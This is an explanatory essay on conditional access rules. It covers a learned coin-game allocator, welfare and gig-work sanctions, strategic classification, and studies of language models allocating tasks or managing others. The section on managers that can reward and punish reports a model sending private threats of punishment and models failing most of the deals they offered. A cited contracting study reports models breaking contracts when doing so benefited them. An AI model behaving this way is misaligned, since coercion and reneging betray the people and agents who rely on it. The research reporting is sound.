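The pool starts with 200 coins. In each round, the allocator offers each player some coins or none. Players decide how much of the offer to return and keep the rest. Each coin they return adds 1.4 coins to the pool, which can hold at most 200. In the main experiments, the game lasted 40 rounds unless the pool ran out first, and players did not know this number.

If the allocator hands out the whole pool each round, players must together return about 71% of it to keep the pool from shrinking. Each player is tempted to return less. When everyone gets an equal share, returning one coin adds only 0.35 coins to that player's next offer.

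Koster and colleagues compared the learned allocator with three simpler rules. The equal rule gives each player a quarter of the pool. The proportional rule divides the pool according to what each player returned in the last round. The mixed rule divides half of the pool each way. One formula covers all three, where *R* is the size of the pool and *m* is the weight on equal shares:

offer = *m* × *R*/4 + (1 − *m*) × *R* × (own return ÷ everyone's returns)

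The equal rule sets *m* to 1, the proportional rule to 0 and the mixed rule to one half.

### How a player gets locked out

Suppose four players each receive 10 coins. Three return 5 each and the fourth returns nothing. The 15 returned coins grow to 21, which the allocator divides.

| Rule | Next offer to each player who returned half | Next offer to the fourth player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5.25 | 5.25 |
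| Mixed | 6.125 | 2.625 |
| Proportional | 7 | 0 |

Under the proportional rule, the fourth player never receives another offer. Players who return nothing get no offer, and this player has nothing to return. Coins can be returned only from a current offer, so the player cannot use the 10 coins they kept.

Under the equal rule, the fourth player is now 5 coins ahead of the other three, so they have good reason to stop returning coins too.

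The mixed rule cuts the fourth player's offer but leaves the player something to return. If all four players return half of their offers from then on, the fourth player's share of the pool rises from 12.5% to 18.75% and then to about 22%, halving the gap to an equal share each round. But the pool shrinks because half is less than the 71% needed to sustain it, and regaining a nearly equal share is worth little if the money has run out by then.

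The proportional rule also penalizes players who return something but less than the others, and the penalty compounds each round. If one player returns 50% each round while the rest return 80%, after five rounds that player is offered less than a tenth of what each of the others is offered. To catch up, the player would have to return everything, and earn nothing, for about 11 rounds.

### Training the allocator

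The researchers first collected 537 games from groups of four people. Some groups played under simple rules, including one that divided the money at random, and others under an early version of the learned allocator.

Next, the researchers trained neural networks to imitate these people. Each network predicted how much one player would return, based on the current offers, everyone's previous returns, the size of the pool and its memory of earlier rounds. These simulated players let the researchers run far more games than they could have paid people to play.

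The allocator then practised on the simulated players. Its reward was the total number of coins all four players kept over 40 rounds. This rewarded the allocator for sustaining the pool, since players keep few coins if the pool collapses early. It did not reward equality, because a coin counted the same whoever received it.

Finally, the researchers tested the trained allocator on new people. The data for the whole project came from 4,952 participants in Britain and the United States.

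### The first test

The first experiment had 640 players in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each rule. The table includes the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything.

| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | About 0.1 |
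| Mixed | 30% | 30% | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | Just under 0.4 |
| Learned | 65% | 36% or 55% | Just over 0.2 |

Players earned about 150% more in total under the learned allocator than under the proportional rule, which came second. Inequality was low under the equal and mixed rules, but in most of those games the pool collapsed and everyone earned little.

One figure in the table is uncertain because of how the results are worded. Koster and colleagues write that 55% of the surviving games still had all four players, which would be about 36% of all games. But no whole number of the 26 surviving games rounds to 55%, while 22 of all 40 games is exactly 55%, so the 55% may refer to all games. If the correct figure is 36%, the learned allocator did only slightly better than the mixed rule, at 30%. On average, more players received an offer under the learned allocator than under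 the equal and proportional rules, but not more than under the mixed rule. Its main advantage over the mixed rule was that people earned more.

In the compliance rule's terms, the proportional rule is the strongest threat, because a player who returns nothing is certain to lose all later offers. Yet it never kept all four players in the game. This may be partly because nobody explained the rules in this first experiment, so players could exclude themselves before they understood the condition. Many parents in Morocco and Medicaid members in Arkansas were also unaware of the conditions they faced.

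Ignorance of the rule cannot be the whole explanation, however. In a later experiment, the researchers told players under the proportional rule how it worked and that the group could sustain the pool if everyone kept 29%. Forty groups played three games in a row under this rule, and their earnings fell from the first game to the third. Earnings rose in another 40 groups, which played under a retrained version of the learned allocator. The rise is also some evidence that players did not learn to exploit the allocator, at least within three games.

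### Scarcity, plenty and second chances

The learned allocator divided the pool more equally when it was full and less equally when it was low. To check that the size of the pool caused this, the researchers gave the allocator false information about it in games with simulated players. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the study, reports that the allocator behaved much like the proportional rule when the researchers understated the pool by 90% and made more equal offers when they overstated it.

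The allocator often cut off players who returned little, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a larger offer. This directs scarce coins to the players most likely to make the pool grow, and brings the others back when there is more to share.

Koster and colleagues suggest that the generous offers coaxed players into returning more. Their evidence is that the allocator's offers were more closely related to what players returned in the same round than to what they had returned earlier. But players can return only what they have received, so a larger offer allows a larger return even if it has no effect on goodwill.

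The allocator also cut off some players who had just returned a sizeable amount. The simpler rule described below did this much less. The game had no fixed standard for how much to return, so these cut-offs were not strictly wrongful. Still, players who thought they had done their part could lose the next offer without being given a reason. Under the compliance rule, this unpredictability weakens the incentive to return coins.

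### A simpler rule

A neural network's decisions are hard to explain to the people they affect, so the researchers looked for a formula that would do much the same thing. They kept the mixture of equal and proportional shares but let the weight on equal shares, *m*, rise with the size of the pool. They tried about a hundred curves on the simulated players and chose the one that produced the highest total earnings:

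*m* = (*R*/200)²²

The large exponent keeps the rule almost entirely proportional until the pool is nearly full. The table shows the formula's results for a player who returned nothing in the last round.

| Coins in the pool | Weight on equal shares | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | 15.4 |
| 180 | 10% | 4.4 |
| 170 | 3% | 1.2 |
| 160 | 0.7% | 0.3 |

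Rules that shared more equally at lower pool sizes did worse in the simulations, because they brought excluded players back with offers too small to matter. Players can contribute only whole coins, so a player offered 0.3 of a coin still can't contribute. Under the chosen formula, excluded players can return once the pool reaches about 169 coins.

How long a player stays excluded therefore depends on how much the other players return. If the pool holds 150 coins and the others return 80% of their offers, it grows to 168 and then to 188, at which point the excluded player gets about 12 coins. If the others return only 70%, the pool never recovers and the player stays excluded, however willing they are to contribute.

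In a second experiment, with 40 groups under each rule, players earned more under both the simpler rule and the learned allocator than under the proportional rule. Total earnings did not differ significantly between the simpler rule and the learned allocator, but the simpler rule left players more equal. The researchers then retrained the allocator on data from 990 games and compared it with the simpler rule, with 80 groups under each. Players earned more in total under the retrained allocator, but the simpler rule again produced less inequality.

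### What players preferred

After these games, players rated the "manager" that had divided their coins. The retrained allocator had produced higher total earnings, but they found the simpler rule fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging people to contribute, and they were more willing to play with it again.

The researchers explained the two managers differently. Players under the simpler rule read that the manager would give to everyone when the pool was large and favour those who had returned the most when it was small. Players under the learned allocator read only that the manager wanted all players to make as much money as possible. The players' ratings may therefore reflect the explanation as well as the rule. The two are hard to separate in practice, because one advantage of a simple rule is that people can explain it.

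Each group also played with and rated only one manager, so the comparison is between average ratings from different people, not choices made by people who had tried both.

### Simulations on networks

Everyone in Koster's game shares one pool. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) instead simulated 50 individuals who each contribute to several small pools shared with their neighbours. The study had no human players. The simulated individuals either cooperate or contribute nothing, and they tend to copy neighbours who are doing better.

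Unlike Koster's players, these individuals contribute from their savings, which living costs also reduce each round. Anyone whose savings fall below a minimum cannot cooperate, even if they want to. The minimum is 5 units on a network where everyone has four neighbours.

Equal shares reduced cooperation to almost nothing. Proportional shares kept about half of the population cooperating and produced a Gini coefficient of about 0.65, because people who stopped contributing received nothing and eventually fell below the minimum. A learned allocator brought cooperation close to 100%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3 on networks with a few highly connected members.

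Oin and colleagues also derived simpler rules from their allocator. The rule for networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours is mostly proportional. It puts about 40% of the weight on equal shares in the poorest neighbourhoods and between 1% and 12% in all others. Koster's simpler rule does the reverse, giving equal shares only when the pool is nearly full.

These results can both be right, because Koster's rule depends on how much the allocator has to give out, while Oin's depends on how much the recipients already have. Recipients' savings make no difference in Koster's game, but in Oin's they determine who is able to cooperate. A welfare office with a large budget and destitute claimants, or a small budget and better-off claimants, would therefore act differently depending on which rule it followed. The 40% figure is also less reliable than the others, since the simpler rule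 matched the learned allocator least well in the poorest neighbourhoods.

The network study also does not independently support Koster's rule. During training, Oin and colleagues had their allocator imitate several existing rules, including Koster's simpler one. Seven of eight training runs succeeded when Koster's rule was included, and none of eight succeeded when it was left out. They removed the pressure to imitate for the second half of training, but training still depended on Koster's rule at the start.

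The learned allocator also performed worse outside its training conditions. Oin and colleagues trained it on games of 200 steps and then ran it for 20,000 steps on new networks. On two of the four types of network, cooperation rose at first and then fell, and inequality increased. A simpler rule that also took account of each pool's position in the network continued to perform well on all four types.

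### When the loss is a real need

A player who is cut off in Koster's game loses very little money. An equal offer from a full pool is 50 coins, of which a player can sustainably keep about 14, worth 11 pence at the game's exchange rate. Five rounds without an offer therefore cost about 57 pence, whereas a British claimant sanctioned for nine days loses £125. A larger offer afterwards can make up for a few missed rounds, but later payments cannot undo an eviction or a missed course of medicine.

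The allocator's reward also doesn't depend on need. If two people each need 10 coins to pay the rent, giving 20 coins to one of them scores as well as giving 10 to each, provided they keep the same total. Some experimenters build need into their games. In *The impact of need on distributive decisions*, each player had a threshold and dropped out before the second stage if their share fell below it. *More Satisfaction, Less Equality*, with 384 participants in Vienna and Hamburg, found that groups met 83% of such thresholds when people could see one another's needs and 78% when they could not. Purely selfish bargaining would have met 67%. Koster's allocator received only the pool, the offers and the returns as input, so it could not have responded to need even if its reward had included it.

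The allocator also has a perfect record of what each player returned. Nobody can fake or lose a return, so most of the wrongful cut-offs in Nebraska, Australia and Chicago could not happen in this game.

### When people have unequal abilities

All four players in Koster's game start with the same offer, and anyone with at least one coin can return something. The game therefore never tested the allocator on a person who was too ill to contribute. Such a person would presumably lose access, get it back, return nothing and lose it again.

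Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tested a learned allocator on players with unequal means. One player received 10 coins each round, and the other three each received an amount between 2 and 10 that was the same for all three. Players could put coins into a shared fund that grew by 60%, and the allocator divided the proceeds. It was trained to win the votes of simulated players.

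This allocator paid people largely according to the share of their own coins they had contributed. On this measure, giving 1 coin out of 2 counted the same as giving 5 out of 10. Those who gave less than about half of their coins got almost nothing back. Human players then tried the allocator and one alternative, and voted for the one they wanted to use again. The learned allocator won 66% of the votes against equal shares and 61% against payment in proportion to the amount contributed. It won 54.5% against a rule based purely on the share of coins given, but had no reliable lead over that rule when starting amounts were most unequal.

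Getting almost nothing back did less lasting damage in this game because every player received new coins each round, whatever they had done. This income worked like an unconditional floor, a minimum share that a person keeps however they behave, so nobody could be locked out.

Judging people's contributions against what they can afford is fairer than holding everyone to the same amount, but it requires information about what each person can afford. The allocator had that information in the game, whereas a welfare office usually has to infer it from records or ask for proof, which creates the same paperwork problems as Medicaid's health exemptions.

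Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, found that unequal means can raise a group's total payoff when every contribution adds the same amount to the return, but lower it when the group has to reach a threshold before it gets the return. An allocator trained on one kind of game could therefore make poor decisions in the other.

### When people cannot leave

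Koster's experiments provide little evidence about exit. Players could not take their coins to another pool, and the researchers left out any game in which someone quit, about 10% of the total. If players who lost their offers were more likely to quit, the results leave out some of the people who fared worst under the rules.

When some people can afford to leave a shared system, it affects those who cannot. In *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality*, groups of four could solve a problem together or pay for private solutions. In half of the 50 groups, some members had more money than others, so they could more easily pay for a private solution. The private option reduced cooperation and widened the wealth gap.

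The length of a cut-off matters more for people with no alternative. Solda and Villeval (2020), in *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, varied how long people stayed out of a group after the other members excluded them. Longer exclusions made people cooperate more on their return, but only when the group had not chosen the length. Koster's experiments did not vary the length separately, so they do not show whether one round would have worked as well as five. Someone who depends on the allocator for food would need to know whether a shorter cut-off would work as well before agreeing to the rule.

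Training a similar allocator for real benefits would also require data on how people behave under many rules, including harmful ones. Koster's team could pay volunteers to play under a random rule, but a welfare office could hardly cut people's benefits at random to collect data. Simulated claimants are a poor substitute if the new rule differs greatly from the old ones. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) warn that models of human behaviour can perform badly outside the conditions they were trained on, and that people who know their behaviour will train the allocator may act strategically to influence it. They add that researchers in the field do not consider such systems ready for real use, especially in sensitive areas such as redistributing wealth.

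## Language models asked to divide scarce resources

Koster's team trained an allocator for one game. A general-purpose language model can do a similar job from a description in a prompt. Researchers have mostly tested this on simulated recipients, but a shop in San Francisco let a language model manage real employees.

### A mayor and twelve workers

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) told each of 20 language models that it was the mayor of a small town. The mayor assigned tasks one at a time to 12 townspeople, who were smaller language models. Whoever got a task earned a commission, even if they failed it, and the others earned nothing. Each of the 63 simulations had 50 maths problems or factual questions. The mayor could reassign a failed task, so a simulation lasted about 100 rounds.

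The researchers grouped the tasks so that the same townspeople tended to do well throughout a simulation. The mayor could therefore get more done by relying on a few townspeople, or get less done by sharing the work more widely. The researchers instructed the mayor to be both fair and efficient.

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each person received. If three of the 12 people shared all the work equally, equality would be 3/12, or 0.25. Efficiency is the number of correct answers relative to the computing time spent on all answers. The overall score is equality times efficiency, apparently calculated for each simulation and then averaged, so multiplying the equality and efficiency columns below doesn't give exactly the overall score. The last column gives each model's place on Arena, a popular ranking of chatbots.

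| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Score | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.525 | 48.20 | 24.20 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.444 | 46.79 | 18.66 | 1 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 | 2 |
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 | – |
| Rule: choose from those with the best record | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 | – |
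| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 | – |

DeepSeek-V3 scored highest of the 20 models and GPT-5 lowest, so general ability was a poor guide to performance. All these models date from 2025, and current models may rank differently. Two one-line rules beat every model, and random choice beat 15 of them.

In Shi and colleagues' study, the most efficient model reached only 57% of the efficiency of the best-record rule, and Grok 4 was barely more efficient than random choice while dividing resources less equally. They conclude that most of the models put total output ahead of equality, but poor judgement about whom to choose seems a better explanation than a strong preference for output.

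At the start of the study, the mayor saw each person's scores on standard tests, which did not show how quickly they worked. Grok 4's choices had a correlation of 0.88 with those scores and only 0.26 with people's later efficiency. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 0.56 and 0.76. Several of the models with the best general rankings kept relying on the initial profile after they had better information.

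The researchers also limited how much nine of the models could write before choosing. When limited to one sentence of reasoning, eight of the nine divided the work less equally. Efficiency rose in five models and fell in four.

The researchers had collected all the townspeople's answers in advance, so nobody could complain, leave or work harder to get more tasks. The study therefore shows how language models divide work, but not how their decisions affect anyone's behaviour.

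### Pressure on the mayor

In a further test, Shi and colleagues put pressure on the mayor to be fairer. The mayor did not threaten the townspeople or promise them anything. The researchers added a sentence or two to the instructions of ten models, using four approaches:

| Approach | Average change in equality | Average change in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Threat: the mayor risks dismissal | +0.08 | −6.26 |
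| Reward: fairness strengthens the mayor's position | +0.08 | −7.28 |
| "Identification" | +0.03 | −2.69 |
| "Internalisation" | +0.02 | −1.03 |

An increase of 0.08 is about what would result if one more of the 12 townspeople got an equal share of the work. The threat affected Claude Sonnet 4 the most, raising its equality by 0.23 but lowering its efficiency by about 18.

Identification was meant to appeal to the group's shared values and the mayor's wish for acceptance, while internalisation was meant to appeal to fairness as a principle. The labels on the two published prompts seem to be swapped, so it is unclear which appeal had which effect. One model's results are also identical for the threat and identification, which looks like a copying error.

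The researchers infer that models respond more to concrete consequences than to moral arguments. But the threat and the reward both began with a direct order, "You must be fair to ensure the welfare of each member", which neither moral appeal contained. The order alone might have produced most of the change. Checking this would require testing the order without a consequence, much as the Moroccan trial tested an education payment without an attendance rule.

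### A guaranteed share of attention

The townspeople had no guaranteed share of the work. *Love for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) describes a chatbot system that gives every user an unconditional minimum and divides the rest according to its history with each user. The system is meant to make the chatbot seem to care more about familiar users.

The floor is a basic reply length, four items from the user's past conversations and one reply per cycle. Users compete for the surplus, which in Cochinescu's example consists of eight unprompted messages, eight extra items from memory and 12 units of additional reply length. The system divides it in proportion to a weight:

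weight = trust × (1 − *e*^(−turns/12))

"Turns" is the number of turns in the user's history. Trust is a number between 0 and 1 that rises by up to 0.04 with each message. Seventy per cent of the possible rise depends on the message's length, up to 30 tokens (words or parts of words). The rest depends on whether the message mentions something from the shared history. The system learns about each user, but Cochinescu fixed in advance what earns a larger share.

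Suppose one user has 40 turns and a trust score of 0.8, which gives a weight of 0.77. A newcomer with four turns and a trust score of 0.1 has a weight of 0.03, and a third user has a weight of 0.25. The first user gets six of the eight unprompted messages, the third gets two, and the newcomer gets none. All three still get the minimum allocation.

In effect, the formula makes extra attention conditional on writing long messages. If two users each send 30 messages without shared references, one averaging 30 tokens per message and the other 10, their weights are 0.77 and 0.26. A user who knew this could raise their weight by padding every message. Someone who types with difficulty would get less attention, however much they valued the conversation. Cochinescu notes that people often write shorter messages as they get to know each other, so the formula could penalise the closeness it is supposed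 to detect.

Cochinescu tested the system with scripted users and a very small language model, and measured how differently the system treated a familiar user and a stranger. In the largest test, with 16 simulated relationships, the difference was 0.23, where 0 means identical treatment. About nine-tenths of that difference remained when the system received a different user's history of the same length, so it was responding mostly to the existence of a history and only slightly to whose it was.

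Strangers got replies of exactly the same quality as from the unmodified model, but this was guaranteed because both versions received identical prompts and random seeds. The test did not cover the case where a floor would be hardest to maintain, when many users compete for a busy system. A floor is still a useful idea. Like a better outside option, it protects people but weakens the threat of a sanction.

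### Managers that can reward and punish

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied recipients that could react, although these were also language models. Five models each received 20 tokens a round and could put some into a fund, which grew by 60% before they divided it equally. In some games, one of the models was the manager and saw what each had contributed. The manager could spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment took three from another model, and each token spent on rewards gave another model three.

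Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of cases in the baseline games, which had no manager, and in every case with a manager. Qwen Plus's rate rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%. Seyedin and colleagues attribute these increases to the manager's power to enforce cooperation. However, the models could talk to each other in the managed games but not in the baseline games. In another experiment without a manager, talking alone raised Grok's rate to 95% and Qwen's to 62%.

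Groups that mixed models provide a fairer comparison, because members could talk whether or not they had a manager. Removing the elected manager reduced cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five mixes that included Qwen, but by only 0.5 points in the mix without it. This suggests that managers helped mainly when a group included an unwilling member. Each mix had only two trials without a manager, and any contribution above zero counted as cooperation.

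A manager did not always have to punish or reward other models to get them to contribute. In six pairings where one model managed four copies of another, at least 91% of contributions were above zero, with no punishments or rewards recorded. The possibility of punishment may have been enough to make the models contribute, or they may have cooperated because they could talk.

The game did not specify how much anyone had to contribute, so managers could choose their own conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered other models rewards for cooperating while campaigning to be manager. It was also the only model to send private warnings about punishment. It sent 13, including one that it would "ensure free-riders face consequences". When the manager's job came with a salary, three models that had never offered private deals began to do so. Only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace were fulfilled.

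Agents that write their own conditions also need to allow for changing circumstances. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that language models negotiating contracts in plain language left out useful contingencies and broke the contracts when doing so benefited them. A work requirement written this way might not cover what happens when someone falls ill.

Models do not always use a better outside option to demand better terms, though it should help them do so. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), a player that could reach its goal alone gained no significant benefit from making a contract. The study had only one run for each combination of model, board and contract type, so this is weak evidence about how models usually bargain.

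### An AI manager with human employees

Andon Labs, a safety startup, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, hired the staff and wrote an attendance policy. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months, but it lost track of its policy.

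Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to look up the policy and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Pirate Wires reports that other behavioural problems contributed to the decision.

A co-founder told reporters that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. This is some evidence against the fear that an AI manager would be especially harsh, but Luna had forgotten the rule rather than chosen to be lenient. Other employees might reasonably have assumed the policy no longer applied, until Luna was reminded of it and started enforcing it.

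Luna's power over the staff was also limited. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. One dismissal, which people at the company prompted and approved, cannot show how a language model would treat employees if it had the final say.

### Who set the conditions

| Setting | Recipients | Who chose the condition? | Could recipients respond? |
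|---|---|---|---|
| Shi's simulated town | 12 language models | Nobody set one for the townspeople | No |
| Cochinescu's chatbot | Scripted users | Cochinescu, through the formula | No |
| Seyedin's game | Language models | The manager, using powers the researchers supplied | Yes, but they could not leave |
| Andon Market | Human employees | Luna | Yes |

Luna's attendance policy shows that a language model can write a condition for real people without being given the wording. But it was an ordinary workplace rule, and Andon Labs had put Luna in charge of the shop. Claude's warnings in Seyedin's game are closer to threats meant to gain compliance, although the researchers had given managers a budget for punishment and told every model to maximise its own earnings.

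None of these studies shows a language model trying to make people comply by withholding something they had been receiving unconditionally. Most could not have detected this, because the recipients could not react or the researchers had already supplied the punishments. A better test would give a model control over something people value and a goal that depends on their cooperation, without suggesting that it use that control to get them to cooperate.

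## Why conditions worked in some cases and failed in others

In Malawi, an attendance rule kept in school some girls who would have dropped out if the money had been unconditional. In Arkansas and Virginia, many people lost health insurance or food aid because of work requirements, with no detectable rise in employment. The table compares these results with the other cases.

| Case | Good | Required act | Record used | Outside option | Main result | Route back |
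|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing ratings | Trips, and priority for better ones | Please riders, accept requests | Average rating, acceptance rate | Other apps or jobs | Slightly better driving after warnings | A course, then better ratings |
| Gig account removals | Trips | Follow the company's rules | Complaints, documents, fraud flags | Other apps, but not in Chicago | Many removals, unknown error rate | Company appeal, sometimes with a union's help |
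| Laws on removals | Trips | The company must justify a removal | The company's case file | As above | No measured effect yet | Arbitration or a city tribunal in New York, company review in the EU |
| Cash transfers | Monthly cash | Send a child to school | School register | The family's other income | Condition raised enrolment in Malawi but not in Morocco | Return to school |
| Benefit sanctions | Unemployment benefit | Look for work, attend appointments | Adviser's notes | Savings, relatives, charity, worse jobs | Faster exits, lower later pay | Comply and wait, or appeal |
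| American work requirements | Health insurance or food aid | Work or train for set hours | Wage data, medical claims, forms | Often no insurance | Fewer people covered, no clear rise in work | Send proof, reapply or appeal |
| Australian suspensions | Unemployment benefit | Complete set tasks | Provider's entries | Savings, relatives, charity | Most people reconnect, some cancellations unlawful | Reconnect within four weeks |
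| Learned allocator | Coins | Return coins to the pool | Exact count | None within the game | Higher total earnings | New offers, usually within five rounds |
| Language models | Tasks, tokens, attention or a shop job | Often none | Test scores, contributions, attendance | Usually none | Little evidence about people | Mostly untested |

These cases differ in too many ways for the table to isolate a cause. But five differences explain much of the pattern: whether people can do what the condition requires, whether the record accurately shows that they did it, how often people who comply lose access anyway, how hard it is to leave, and whether people can get access back.

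### Five differences

A threat can change only what people control. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) limits its model to continuing choices, such as paying taxes or staying eligible for a benefit, and excludes criminal histories and medical diagnoses. Medicaid's work requirement involves both choices and diagnoses. A healthy member may be able to find volunteer work, but a member with cancer can only try to prove the diagnosis. Most girls in Malawi could attend school, though new mothers rarely could. In Australia, about half of the people assessed late in the penalty process were unable to meet their requirements.

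Compliance records worked best in Malawi, where surprise roll calls matched the school registers. Documents are less reliable evidence of fraud. Uber lists scans, photocopies and phone screenshots among the "common missteps" it associates with fraudulent documents, so a driver with genuine insurance could get into trouble for sending the wrong kind of image. Lori Simmons of the Chicago Gig Alliance, a drivers' group, told Knowles and Green that insurance cards were the documents most often involved in the wrongful removals the group saw.

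An average error rate can hide large differences between people. Suppose the state can automatically verify nine out of ten people who comply and never cuts them off, but the tenth works for cash and has a 50% chance of losing access. Only 5% of people who comply lose access overall, but for those who work for cash, the errors halve the value of complying, even if everyone who ignores the condition loses access.

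How hard it is to leave also affects how people respond. Some low-paid British workers gave up Universal Credit when appointments clashed with their jobs, while a driver with a car loan may have to put up with much more. Uber shares information with other companies about drivers it removed for the most serious safety incidents, such as sexual assault. In Chicago, even a driver removed over a document problem loses the licence needed to work for a competitor. NBC Chicago's *Chicago Rideshare* describes this as an unintended consequence of the city's law.

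When people can easily regain access after breaking a condition, they have less to fear from breaking it, but they still have a reason to comply afterwards. A girl in Malawi who missed too much school one month lost about $10 and could earn the next payment by going back. If that month had ended her payments permanently, she could have lost almost $200 over the two years. That might have frightened more girls into attending, but a girl who had lost the money would have had no financial reason to go back. Under the proportional rule in the coin game, players who returned nothing permanently lost their incentive to comply in the same way.

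### The compliance rule in Malawi and Arkansas

Under the compliance rule, a threat is worth the value of the access at stake multiplied by how much compliance reduces the chance of losing it. In Malawi, monthly checks and accurate registers made that reduction close to 100 percentage points, so the threat of losing a $10 payment was worth nearly $10 a month.

In Arkansas, most people who had to file their own paperwork lost coverage. Suppose the chance of losing it was 60% for those who worked enough and 100% for those who did not, and that coverage was worth $300 a month. Working enough would then raise the chance of keeping coverage by 40 percentage points, which is worth $120 a month. Spread over 80 hours of work, that is $1.50 an hour on top of the wage. If perfect records ensured that everyone who worked enough kept coverage, it would be $3.75. Either amount might persuade someone who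 was undecided about a job, but neither would help someone who could not find one.

Arkansas also had far fewer people whose behaviour could change. In Malawi, the condition kept about a fifth of the girls who would have dropped out with unconditional money in school. If the Arkansas rule had changed the behaviour of a fifth of the people who were neither complying nor exempt, that would have been less than 1% of everyone subject to it. Better records would have prevented many people from losing coverage, but they could not have raised employment much.

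### Changing the features

Strategic classification is the study of how people change the facts a decision depends on, called features, to get a better decision. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) model this as a two-move game. A decision-maker publishes a rule, and each person then changes their features if they would gain more from the better decision than they would lose by making the change.

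Their example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because this number predicts success at school. Parents who learn of the rule can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose books cost $1 each and parents will spend up to $50 to get a child admitted. If the school wants homes with 100 books and sets the cutoff there, families with only 50 can buy enough to qualify. A cutoff of 150 keeps those families out, but families who honestly met the original standard with 100 books must now spend $50 on books they don't want.

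An alternative is to keep the rule secret, but people can often work it out from the system's decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

The basic model assumes that people know the rule and respond rationally. According to *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), recent evidence shows that people manipulate their features in ways that differ substantially from what the model predicts. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to people who do not fully understand the rule or how their actions affect their features. This version is closer to what happened in Arkansas, where many people had never heard of the requirement.

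People can also misreport how much they need something. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) simulated an allocator that updated its internal prices after every round. Self-interested software agents learned to misstate their needs because each report affected later prices. The agents became nearly truthful when the allocator held prices fixed for longer, made some random allocations and charged carefully designed payments. A welfare office could update its rules less often, but it could hardly charge claimants for benefits.

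### When a score rewards effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan use a school example to show how the choice of measurements affects gaming. A student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test mark and the homework mark. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark only, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark only. The table shows what a student with 10 hours would get if the points simply add up.

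| Use of 10 hours | Test | Homework | Grade if both count equally | Grade if the test counts for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cheat on the test | 30 | 0 | 15 | 24 |
| Copy homework | 0 | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| Cheat for 5 hours, copy for 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

When the two marks count equally, studying gives the best grade, even though it is the slower way to raise either mark. When the test counts for more than two-thirds of the grade, cheating gives a better grade.

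Now suppose cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. Five hours of each gives 25 on both the test and the homework, compared with 20 for studying. No weighting of the two marks can make studying the best choice, so the teacher has to make cheating harder or find another measurement.

When a score depends on a single measurement, people raise it in whatever way is easiest. A British work coach who counts job applications rewards the quickest ones, however hopeless. Uber's star ratings similarly reward snacks and conversation if they raise the average more easily than careful driving does. Uber says that when riders' complaints trigger a review, it may check whether phone sensors show safer driving. Like the homework mark, this adds a second measure, which good driving improves but a free bottle of water doesn't.

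The condition in Malawi also relied on a single measurement, the school register, but it was hard for students to raise their recorded attendance without going to school. The register did not measure learning, so the condition could raise attendance without doing much for test scores.

### Performative power and the outside option

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a measure of how far a platform can change its participants' behaviour. Performative power is the largest change from current behaviour, averaged across participants, that the platform could cause by adopting any one of the rules available to it.

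In their model of a single platform that accepts or rejects people, participants will spend no more on changing their features than acceptance is worth to them beyond their outside option. This sets a ceiling:

performative power ≤ 2 × *k* × (value of access − value of outside option)

Here *k* is the most change that one unit of spending can produce. The factor of 2 allows for people who have already changed in one direction under the old rule and would change in the opposite direction under a new one. If *k* is 1 and access is worth 500, the ceiling is 1,000 for people with no outside option. An outside option worth 300 lowers it to 400.

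The amount in brackets is the loss *L* in the compliance rule. The model assumes the platform applies its rule without mistakes. If it made mistakes, people would spend only up to (*q* − *w*) × *L* to comply, so wrongful cut-offs should reduce a platform's power as well as harm participants.

Competition can reduce this power much further. In a version of the model with two interchangeable companies, neither has any performative power once both have settled on their best rules. A driver who can switch between Uber and Lyft has less reason to obey either, even though the two are not perfect substitutes.

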